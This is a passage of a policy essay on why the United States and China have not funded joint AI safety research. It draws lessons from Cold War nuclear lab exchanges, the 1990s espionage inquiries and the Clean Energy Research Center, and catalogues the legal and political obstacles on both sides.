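American and Soviet weapons scientists met through the 1988 experiment, and their laboratories began working together in earnest after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, helped start the program. Russia was in turmoil, and Washington feared that somebody would steal nuclear material or hire away weapons experts. The scientists began with basic research, which built enough trust for them to move on to protecting nuclear materials. Hecker credits American aid with averting a "nuclear security nightmare". Most of the cooperation on securing nuclear materials ended in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea.

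Chinese scientists toured Los Alamos in 1978 and later did basic physics research at its accelerator. From 1984 the US Energy Department trained Chinese specialists in nuclear safeguards, the measurements and records used to check whether any nuclear material is missing. Hecker says that five of them who spent long periods at American laboratories laid the foundation of China's safeguards system.

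The Americans learned a great deal too. Agnew visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur and took rock samples back for Los Alamos to analyse. Five Americans, three of whom worked in foreign intelligence analysis, toured the site and other weapons facilities in 1990. Hecker visited the main Chinese weapons laboratory in October 1994 and found the facilities "quite primitive", but he did not know that China carried out a nuclear test that week.

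A formal program between the laboratories began in 1994. Hecker wanted to start with basic science, as in Russia, but a committee from six parts of the US government limited the work to safeguards and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 American and Chinese engineers spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear materials to Chinese officials. The demonstration was the program's most important activity, and Hecker hoped it would lead to work on verifying a ban on nuclear tests.

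### What the espionage inquiries found

The program collapsed in 1999. A House committee led by Christopher Cox, a Republican, had been investigating whether American satellite companies helped China improve its rockets, and in October 1998 it extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995, an informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China knew details of the W88, an advanced American warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons. It released a public version of its report on 25 May 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999).

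By then the New York Times had reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker still calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

A team from the intelligence agencies assessed the damage in April 1999, and a panel led by retired admiral David Jeremiah reviewed its work. The evidence varies greatly from one accusation to another.

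| Claim | What investigators established |
|---|---|
| China obtained secret information about American warheads by espionage | The intelligence agencies concluded that it did |
| The information sped up China's weapons program | The agencies said "probably", but could not measure the effect |
| China copied American warheads | Jeremiah's panel thought it more likely that China used the information in its own designs |
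| The information came from Los Alamos | Nobody has proved it |
| Lee spied for China | Prosecutors never charged him with it |
| The laboratory exchanges were the source | Nobody has shown it, and the informant came forward before the joint projects began |
| Satellite companies broke export rules | Loral and Hughes paid $14 million and $32 million after the government charged them with violations |

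"We can't determine how much they got," a senior intelligence official said of China's collection of American nuclear secrets, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). He said some secrets might have come from careless remarks by American scientists at conferences, which is a reason to worry about any contact between experts. China had begun an ambitious effort to collect nuclear secrets from American laboratories by the late 1970s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*. Friendly scientific visits began in the same decade.

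But China had other sources and its own reasons to modernise. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 1999 that China had been trying to modernise its missiles for well over a decade. Jeremiah's panel found no sign at that time that the stolen information had improved China's deployed weapons, and urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts before giving them up.

Beijing broke off contact with the American laboratories. In the early 2000s Linton Brooks, the Bush administration's nuclear security chief, tried to restore it. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks got his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian had personal reasons to insist, because Cox's accusations had led many Chinese people to believe that their country's celebrated weapons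 scientists were thieves.

Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes resumed. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes technical workshops that Stanford University, where Hecker moved in 2005, ran with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020. Official cooperation has since stalled again. In July 2026, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, held unofficial talks at the training centre to keep experts in contact (NTI, 2026).

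Hecker thinks that ending the exchanges deprived the United States of one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons program. His account could also help American critics of the exchanges, because he believes the Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories recruited people, organised research and checked computer codes against experiments. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines. If he is right, China gained something valuable from legal contact, and vetting documents for secrets would not have stopped it.

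### The Clean Energy Research Center

The US–China Clean Energy Research Center is the closest precedent for a joint research program with a regular budget. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced it in November 2009. It was a network of teams rather than a single laboratory, and each government ran its own secretariat.

The US–China Clean Energy Research Center had at least $150 million in public and private funding for 2011 to 2015, half from each country, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental policy. Each country's $75 million would have paid for about 37 of the $2 million teams in the paired-grant example. Three consortia studied energy-efficient buildings, clean vehicles and cleaner ways to burn coal. According to *China-US collaboration on clean energy research* (2010), the American coal team was to receive $25 million and included Lawrence Livermore,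 one of the three weapons laboratories that had taken part in the exchanges of the 1990s.

Both governments endorsed rules on inventions before work began at the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center. The center's *Intellectual Property* explains that when a jointly funded project produced an invention, the project's participants in both countries had the right to a non-exclusive licence. For example, if an American and a Chinese engineer developed a better window coating together, participants on both sides could use it. The rules also provided a way to settle disputes.

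In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that American participants in the US–China Clean Energy Research Center had made faster progress by working with leading Chinese scientists and had used test facilities unavailable at home. It also wanted the Energy Department to monitor results more closely, so the center's benefits are hard to measure. A Chinese government evaluator called the center "win-win".

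Obama and Xi Jinping, Hu's successor, extended the program for 2016 to 2020, according to Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *China-US Clean Energy Research Center (CERC)*, and added research on water used in energy production. The new work had a planned budget of $50 million over five years, again split evenly, as Breaking Energy's *Department of Energy Selects U.C. Berkeley to Lead Consortium* (2015) reported. The program does not seem to have been extended again. It continued through one change of president in each country, but its long-term funding depended on agreement between the two countries' leaders.

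### How well the comparison with AI holds

*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls American–Soviet work on verification instructive for AI, "while not completely analogous". It concludes that the United States and China should be able to share good methods for testing whether attackers can get models to help with biological or chemical weapons. How much the nuclear cases support this depends on the differences between bombs and software.

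Inspectors can count nuclear tests and estimate their size from ground tremors thousands of kilometres away. Nobody can detect AI training from that distance, although inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's power use. An AI version of the 1988 experiment might consist of two declared training runs of a public model, one in each country. Each team would attach its own sensors to both sets of chips, estimate how much computing each run used and compare its estimates with the logs.

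That would measure the sensors' accuracy but not how well they resist cheating, because the hosts would be cooperating, as they were in 1988. A nuclear test also destroys the bomb, whereas a trained model can be copied and run on any suitable computer, so inspectors who verified the size of a training run would still not know who has the model or what they use it for.

Copying matters less when countries share safety methods. The United States could not take back the idea of a nuclear lock once it had explained it, just as it could not take back a published way to train a model. But the lock had little use beyond controlling weapons, while a training method that makes a model more obedient also makes it a better product.

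Ownership is a bigger difference. In 1988 the two governments controlled the bombs, the test sites and the scientists, and could commit all of them to the experiment. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, so CAISI would need their consent. The Clean Energy Research Center shows that private money and government programs can be combined when everyone agrees on the rules first. But its rules protected inventions, which companies can patent, and AI developers rely much more on secrecy. A project confined to public models would avoid the problem, but researchers would learn less about the most capable systems.

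The 1988 experiment also served a treaty. Because the treaty's limit was 150 kilotons, the scientists could work out how accurate their instruments needed to be. No agreement between the United States and China limits the size of a training run, so engineers building a verification tool would have to guess which errors matter. The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the expected test ban. The Clean Energy Research Center worked without a treaty because neither country needed to check the other's promises.

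AI verification research will probably achieve less than the 1988 US–Soviet Joint Verification Experiment did, but that is not a good reason to delay it. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty went unratified for 16 years, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on how to verify compliance. Private scientists helped to break the deadlock. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to monitor nuclear test sites in both countries with seismic stations, before the governments had agreed on a verification method.

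### Which position each case supports

| Case | Position it supports | Main weakness as a precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment | Research together, at least on testing instruments | Both governments already wanted the treaties |
| Locks for the Soviet Union | Research separately and exchange results | The device was simple, and the sharing went one way |
| Refusal of locks to China | Share nothing | China may have got help from Russia anyway |
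| American and Russian laboratories | Research together | Russia needed American help and was less of a rival at the time |
| American and Chinese laboratories | Research together on guarding nuclear materials | The work was narrow and did not survive a scandal |
| Clean Energy Research Center | Research together, with each country paying its own side | Its subjects had little military value |

The espionage does not clearly support any of the three positions. China was stealing American nuclear secrets while scientists from the two countries were meeting, but the known thefts would support a ban on joint work only if the meetings had made them easier, which nobody has established. The scandal is better evidence that accusations can end a useful program before anyone knows whether they are true.

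Hecker's account of what Chinese scientists learned from their visits is a more awkward precedent for supporters of joint research. Engineers on a mixed AI team would see how their partners choose experiments, divide up work and decide when a result is reliable. Chinese AI companies probably have less to learn from this than China's weapons laboratory did in 1994, since they already train models that compete with American ones. Exchanging documents would reveal less than working together, so cautious governments have a reason to start there. But that would also give up what Mikhailov and Avrorin valued most about the joint work in 1988.

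## Why no joint program has been funded

Presidents Obama and Hu announced the Clean Energy Research Center in 2009, and its first five-year budget began in 2011. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and agreed to keep talking about AI, but by early December no government-funded joint program on technical AI safety was publicly known.

A small joint program could exist without much publicity. American agencies can sign arrangements with Chinese counterparts under a general agreement on science and technology. In an April letter to the State Department, the House Oversight Committee (2026) complained that agencies do not have to report these arrangements and that no central system tracks them. Even so, officials would have struggled to keep a joint AI project quiet in a year when Congress was asking about such work.

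The known exceptions are modest. Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) says scientific cooperation now concentrates on non-sensitive research, and mentions AI dialogues for young people. In March, students from Muscatine High School in Iowa discussed uses of AI with students at a school in Shijiazhuang.

Public money also reaches joint research indirectly. An American professor with a National Science Foundation grant can write a paper with a Chinese professor funded by the foundation's Chinese equivalent. They will credit both agencies in the paper, although neither agency chose the subject or the partner. In 2024 the House Select Committee on China counted more than 8,000 papers that researchers with Pentagon funding had written with Chinese colleagues. Its members treated the number as a scandal. That reaction helps explain why an agency might tolerate such papers but hesitate to announce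 a program for them.

### The science agreement

The United States and China signed their science and technology agreement in 1979. It lapsed in August 2024 after several short extensions, and the two governments renewed it for five years that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement*. The new version covers only basic research. McKenzie (2024), a reporter at the American Institute of Physics, wrote that it explicitly excludes work related to developing critical and emerging technologies.

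Reporters in both countries took this to exclude AI. The Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* named AI and quantum computing as excluded fields. Lan (2024), in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, listed climate, oceanography, geology and influenza among the subjects still covered. A State Department official gave earthquake sensor data as another example of what is still covered, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

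The White House's list of critical and emerging technologies, updated in February 2024, includes technologies for improving AI safety. Officials who followed that list would probably treat a verification tool as excluded, though supporters of joint research could argue that checking AI systems is different from developing them. A more sympathetic official would still need other agencies to agree, because the renewal came with a stricter review of joint projects across the US government, according to the South China Morning Post.

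The renewal also removed some protection for researchers outside government. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* notes that the agreement used to encourage cooperation between universities and laboratories. China IPR (2025), a blog on Chinese intellectual property law, criticizes the new text for covering only governments, because private participants are often more vulnerable when relations are bad. The blog also cited press reports that the State Department would close the office responsible for science agreements, which might make it harder to request an exception for AI safety.

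The exclusion is an obstacle to joint research but does not prohibit it, and the two governments could sign a separate arrangement for AI safety at any time. The exclusion also does not explain why they funded nothing before December 2024. They had little time to do so, however, because governments began to take AI safety seriously in 2023, the year the agreement first came close to lapsing.

### American lists, licences and grant conditions

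In 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on the Entity List. American exporters need a licence to send either of them anything covered by the export rules, and the department usually refuses. Both would be natural partners for joint research, since the academy belongs to China's network of AI safety institutions and Zhipu's chief scientist signed the Venice statement.

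A listing does not forbid joint papers or conversation, because the export rules do not cover information that anyone can read. It restricts only what is sent to the listed organisation, so CAISI could download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and test it, but an American laboratory could not send Z.ai a controlled chip to repeat the test. A committee of several departments can add an organisation to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a potential partner on it.

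If an American engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague there, US export rules treat this as an export to China. The rules exempt published information and basic research that the scientists intend to publish, so a joint project could avoid most licences by working in public from the start. Private advice about an advanced chip's unpublished design could still require a licence.

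The US government can extend these controls quickly. According to the Asia Society, the government used export rules in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it feared that adversaries would get around the model's safeguards. A joint team that relied on a closed American model could lose access during an experiment, which is another reason to use a model that anyone can download.

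American scientists also have to follow research-security rules when they apply for grants. A 2021 presidential memorandum told agencies to make applicants disclose foreign support and affiliations. The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act denies federal research money to people in foreign recruitment programs that Congress considers malign. Scientists can still work openly with Chinese partners under these rules, but mistakes now have more serious consequences.

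Fear of making a mistake may deter joint projects more than the rules themselves do. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, on charges of hiding Chinese ties in a grant application. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later. A university lawyer who remembers such cases has reason to advise against even a lawful joint project.

### What Congress has tried to ban

Some members of Congress want to forbid joint research. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to ban Americans from developing AI in China or with many Chinese organisations. It did not get out of committee that year. In September 2025 the House added a broader measure to its annual defence bill. The measure would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with people at Chinese institutions it classed as hostile. Universities objected,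 and Congress left the measure out of the final law in December.

Neither proposal exempted safety research. Both failed, so Congress had not imposed a general ban by the end of 2025, but a scientist planning a three-year project has to consider whether the next attempt will succeed.

Congress can restrict joint research with a short provision in a spending law. Since 2011, annual spending laws have barred NASA from using its money for bilateral work with China or Chinese companies unless it certifies in advance that the activity would not transfer sensitive technology or involve officials implicated in human-rights abuses. NASA has done some limited work under this exception, including an exchange of data about China's Chang'e-4 Moon landing in 2019.

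The same provision has covered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which coordinates research across the government and might otherwise organise an AI safety program. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials. Congress could stop joint AI safety work by adding the NSF and CAISI to the provision. If Congress included the certification clause, an open-source project would have a good chance of qualifying, since its members could show that they had shared nothing secret.

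### Chinese restrictions

China's rules give its scientists similar reasons for caution. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires a government security assessment before anyone sends "important data" abroad. The term covers data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety, so officials have plenty of discretion in applying it. In 2024 the Cyberspace Administration exempted data generated in academic cooperation if it contains neither personal information nor important data.

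Recordings of the current in one rented chip's power cable would probably qualify, but those from a working data centre might not, because they could reveal how many advanced chips it has. Researchers could not tell from the rule alone, so they would have to ask a regulator or take the risk.

The risk has grown since China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023. The law now covers documents and data "related to national security and interests" even if they aren't marked secret. A Chinese engineer who sent an American partner a list of weaknesses in a monitoring system might worry that an official would later consider it security information. An American visitor who asked for the list might worry about the same thing.

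Travel restrictions in both countries are another obstacle. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. Other reports that month said some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Academics at Chinese state universities commonly need their employer's approval to go abroad. Since 2020, the United States has refused visas to graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military.

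Engineers can write software without meeting, and Xiao's proposal for online meetings and venues in third countries would avoid some of these limits. But the Soviet scientists who valued the 1988 experiment praised the weeks of work in the same place. If the engineers never meet, the governments lose much of the trust they hoped to gain from a joint project.

### The politics of 2026

None of the rules described so far would forbid the two presidents from starting a small program. Events partly determine whether they want to, and the events of 2026 made such a program harder to defend.

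American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models in April and again in September, less than two weeks before Bessent and He held the first AI dialogue in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that experts still saw room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management.

In November Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned after admitting to an affair. American security services suspected that the woman was a Chinese intelligence asset, which China's Foreign Ministry called "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that company or national secrets had leaked. Rediff reported that Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi did not discuss the affair in Shenzhen.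 The case has nothing to do with safety research, but it will probably make American executives and scientists more cautious about even innocent Chinese contacts.

On 15 November, three days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was preparing at the time to exchange testing practices with the people the rule targeted.

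Supporters of joint research should read the rule closely, because it affects some of the arrangements they have proposed. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which makes each chip worth about 16,000 units:

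- 100 chips × 16,000 = 1.6 million units, or 13 percent of the limit
- 1,000 chips × 16,000 = 16 million units, or a third over the limit

The small trusted cluster described earlier would therefore be well under the limit, but a shared cluster of 1,000 chips would need a licence if Chinese companies could use all of it. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit also applies across linked data centres, so splitting the cluster between two sites would not avoid the licence requirement. Universities are not companies, but lawyers would want the Commerce Department to confirm that it does not treat state laboratories as companies either.

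The rule creates a separate difficulty for a neutral host, because sending any number of advanced chips to Singapore now requires a licence, except for some chips belonging to American-owned businesses. But it also removes an earlier control on exporting AI model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration wrote that control but nobody enforced it, so removing it will probably change little.

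On the day the chip rule came out, the State Department announced that ten countries, including Singapore and Britain, had agreed to protect their AI supply chains and work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) paraphrases China's Foreign Ministry as objecting to "closed, exclusive groupings". Singapore and Britain are the most likely hosts for joint tests, and Beijing now has another reason to doubt their neutrality.

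China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American curbs during the week of the summit, according to The Straits Times. The ministry's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. A new Congress takes office in January, and an analyst at the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on AI chips.

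The talks continued despite all this. Trump returned from Asia and told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, though he had previously resisted regulating it. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In an AFP article carried by The Straits Times, Chan said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve such discussions. McGuire was less hopeful after the September summit, saying that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up (VOA).

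Politics had not stopped the two governments from talking by early December, but it may still stop them from funding joint research. Talks commit an official to little and can be ended the next day, whereas a grant to work with Chinese engineers creates a budget line that opponents can attack for years.

### Agencies that cannot deliver

The Asia Society offers a different explanation, an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people with the power to make decisions. Even when leaders agree on something, no agency can turn the agreement into regular work. The Asia Society predicts a process of at least one or two years, beginning with narrow subjects such as cybersecurity and biological misuse.

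A US effort to learn more about AI models has also made joint research with China harder. An executive order in June 2026 set up a process for testing models for dangerous hacking ability, under which developers are invited to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Security agencies lead the work with CAISI's help, and the test itself will be classified. This should improve what Washington knows about models, but officials will not be able to discuss the tests that matter most to them with China.

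The American cabinet is also divided. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, favours selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish, according to KJZZ. Bessent leads the dialogue but needs Lutnick's CAISI testers for its technical content.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates chatbots, the industry ministry sets technical standards, the science ministry funds research and the security ministries deal with hacking. None of them specialises in the risks of the most advanced models. China has an official list of those risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee revised it in September 2025 to grade risks by severity. The Asia Society suggests using the framework as a reference for technical talks. It also says American officials, including CAISI's, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

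The incident channel has probably been slow to open because it needs people who can judge an incident at short notice and have the authority to tell a foreign government about it. According to Reuters sources cited by VOA, the channel was not yet working two months after Trump and Xi agreed on it, and the two sides still relied on direct contact between senior officials.

Weak institutions are a less convincing explanation for the lack of research money. The NSF and its Chinese counterpart already know how to choose projects and pay scientists, and they need no authority over AI companies to fund two university teams studying a public model. The Asia Society itself calls mistrust and competition "fundamental" and says only that weak institutions can stop cooperation even when leaders want it.

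### What would stop an open-source verification tool

The paired grant described earlier, for an open-source tool that detects AI training, is a fair test of these explanations because few projects would be easier to permit.

| Obstacle | Effect on the project | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Science agreement excludes AI | Would probably stop an official program under the agreement | The two governments, by signing a separate arrangement |
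| Entity List | Would stop shipments to a listed partner, so the Americans would choose another | The American committee that manages the list, unanimously |
| Export rules on technology | Would slow unpublished work | The teams, by publishing as they go, or the Commerce Department, by a written ruling |
| November chip rule | Little, with so few chips, but equipment for a Singapore site could need a licence | The Commerce Department |
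| American research-security rules | Would slow the application | The NSF and the American university |
| Chinese data and secrecy laws | Would slow the exchange of recordings, or stop it if officials called them important data | The Cyberspace Administration |
| Travel limits | Would slow the work and reduce contact | Chinese employers and both governments |
| No senior official willing to sponsor it | Would stop it | Trump and Xi, or officials they trust |
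| No agency in charge | Would slow it | Either government, by naming one |

The law would stop this project only if the governments insisted on running it under the existing agreement or with a listed partner. The other legal obstacles would delay it. The American team might spend three months seeking a Commerce Department ruling and another three satisfying its university, while the Chinese team sought permission to send recordings abroad. If both teams did their paperwork at the same time, the project might start six months late.

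If a foundation gave each team $2 million, the US–China science agreement would be irrelevant and most federal grant conditions would not apply, though export rules and Chinese law still would. The engineers could probably begin within a year. But the reason to build tools together is to produce ones both governments trust, and neither would trust a tool just because a foundation had paid for it. Each would need to let its own engineers help build the tools or at least try to break them.

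A privately funded project would also need the Chinese government's consent in practice, because of the Chinese researchers' ties to the state. A US university can accept foundation money without federal approval, but its president might still consult a member of Congress before announcing a partnership with a Chinese laboratory.

### Telling law, politics and capacity apart

A full list of joint projects in the fields that the science agreement still allows would be better evidence of how much the exclusion of AI matters than further argument about the agreement's wording. If American and Chinese agencies are starting joint work on earthquakes and influenza but not on AI, the exclusion is probably holding back joint AI work. If they are starting almost nothing in any field, the cause must be wider. The House Oversight Committee asked the State Department in April whether it tracks such projects.

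A research team could ask the Commerce Department for an advisory opinion on whether the verification tool needs an export licence, as any exporter may. The team could also ask for a written exemption for safety research in a public comment on the November rule, due by 19 January 2027. If the department agreed that the project needed no licence and the agencies still refused to fund it, export law would be a weak explanation for the refusal.

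The incident channel is a better test of capacity, because no known law forbids it and both leaders have endorsed it. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create the Board of Trade, which first met in November, so six months seems a reasonable time for the same officials to set up something new. By that standard the channel should be working by late March 2027. A delay because technical staff are missing or companies have no duty to report incidents would support the Asia Society's explanation, while a delay because trained staff are waiting for permission to open the line would suggest a political cause.

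Politics and limited agency capacity are hard to separate completely as causes, because politicians decide how much capacity an agency has. For example, the White House weakened the office that would run joint tests when it removed CAISI's director after four days for political reasons. An offer of private funding would help distinguish the two causes. If a foundation offered to pay for the open-source tool and both governments agreed not to interfere, the main obstacle would have been government unwillingness to spend public money on it. If either government blocked the project even though the model and code were public and taxpayers paid nothing, it would be hard to attribute the decision to anything but politics.
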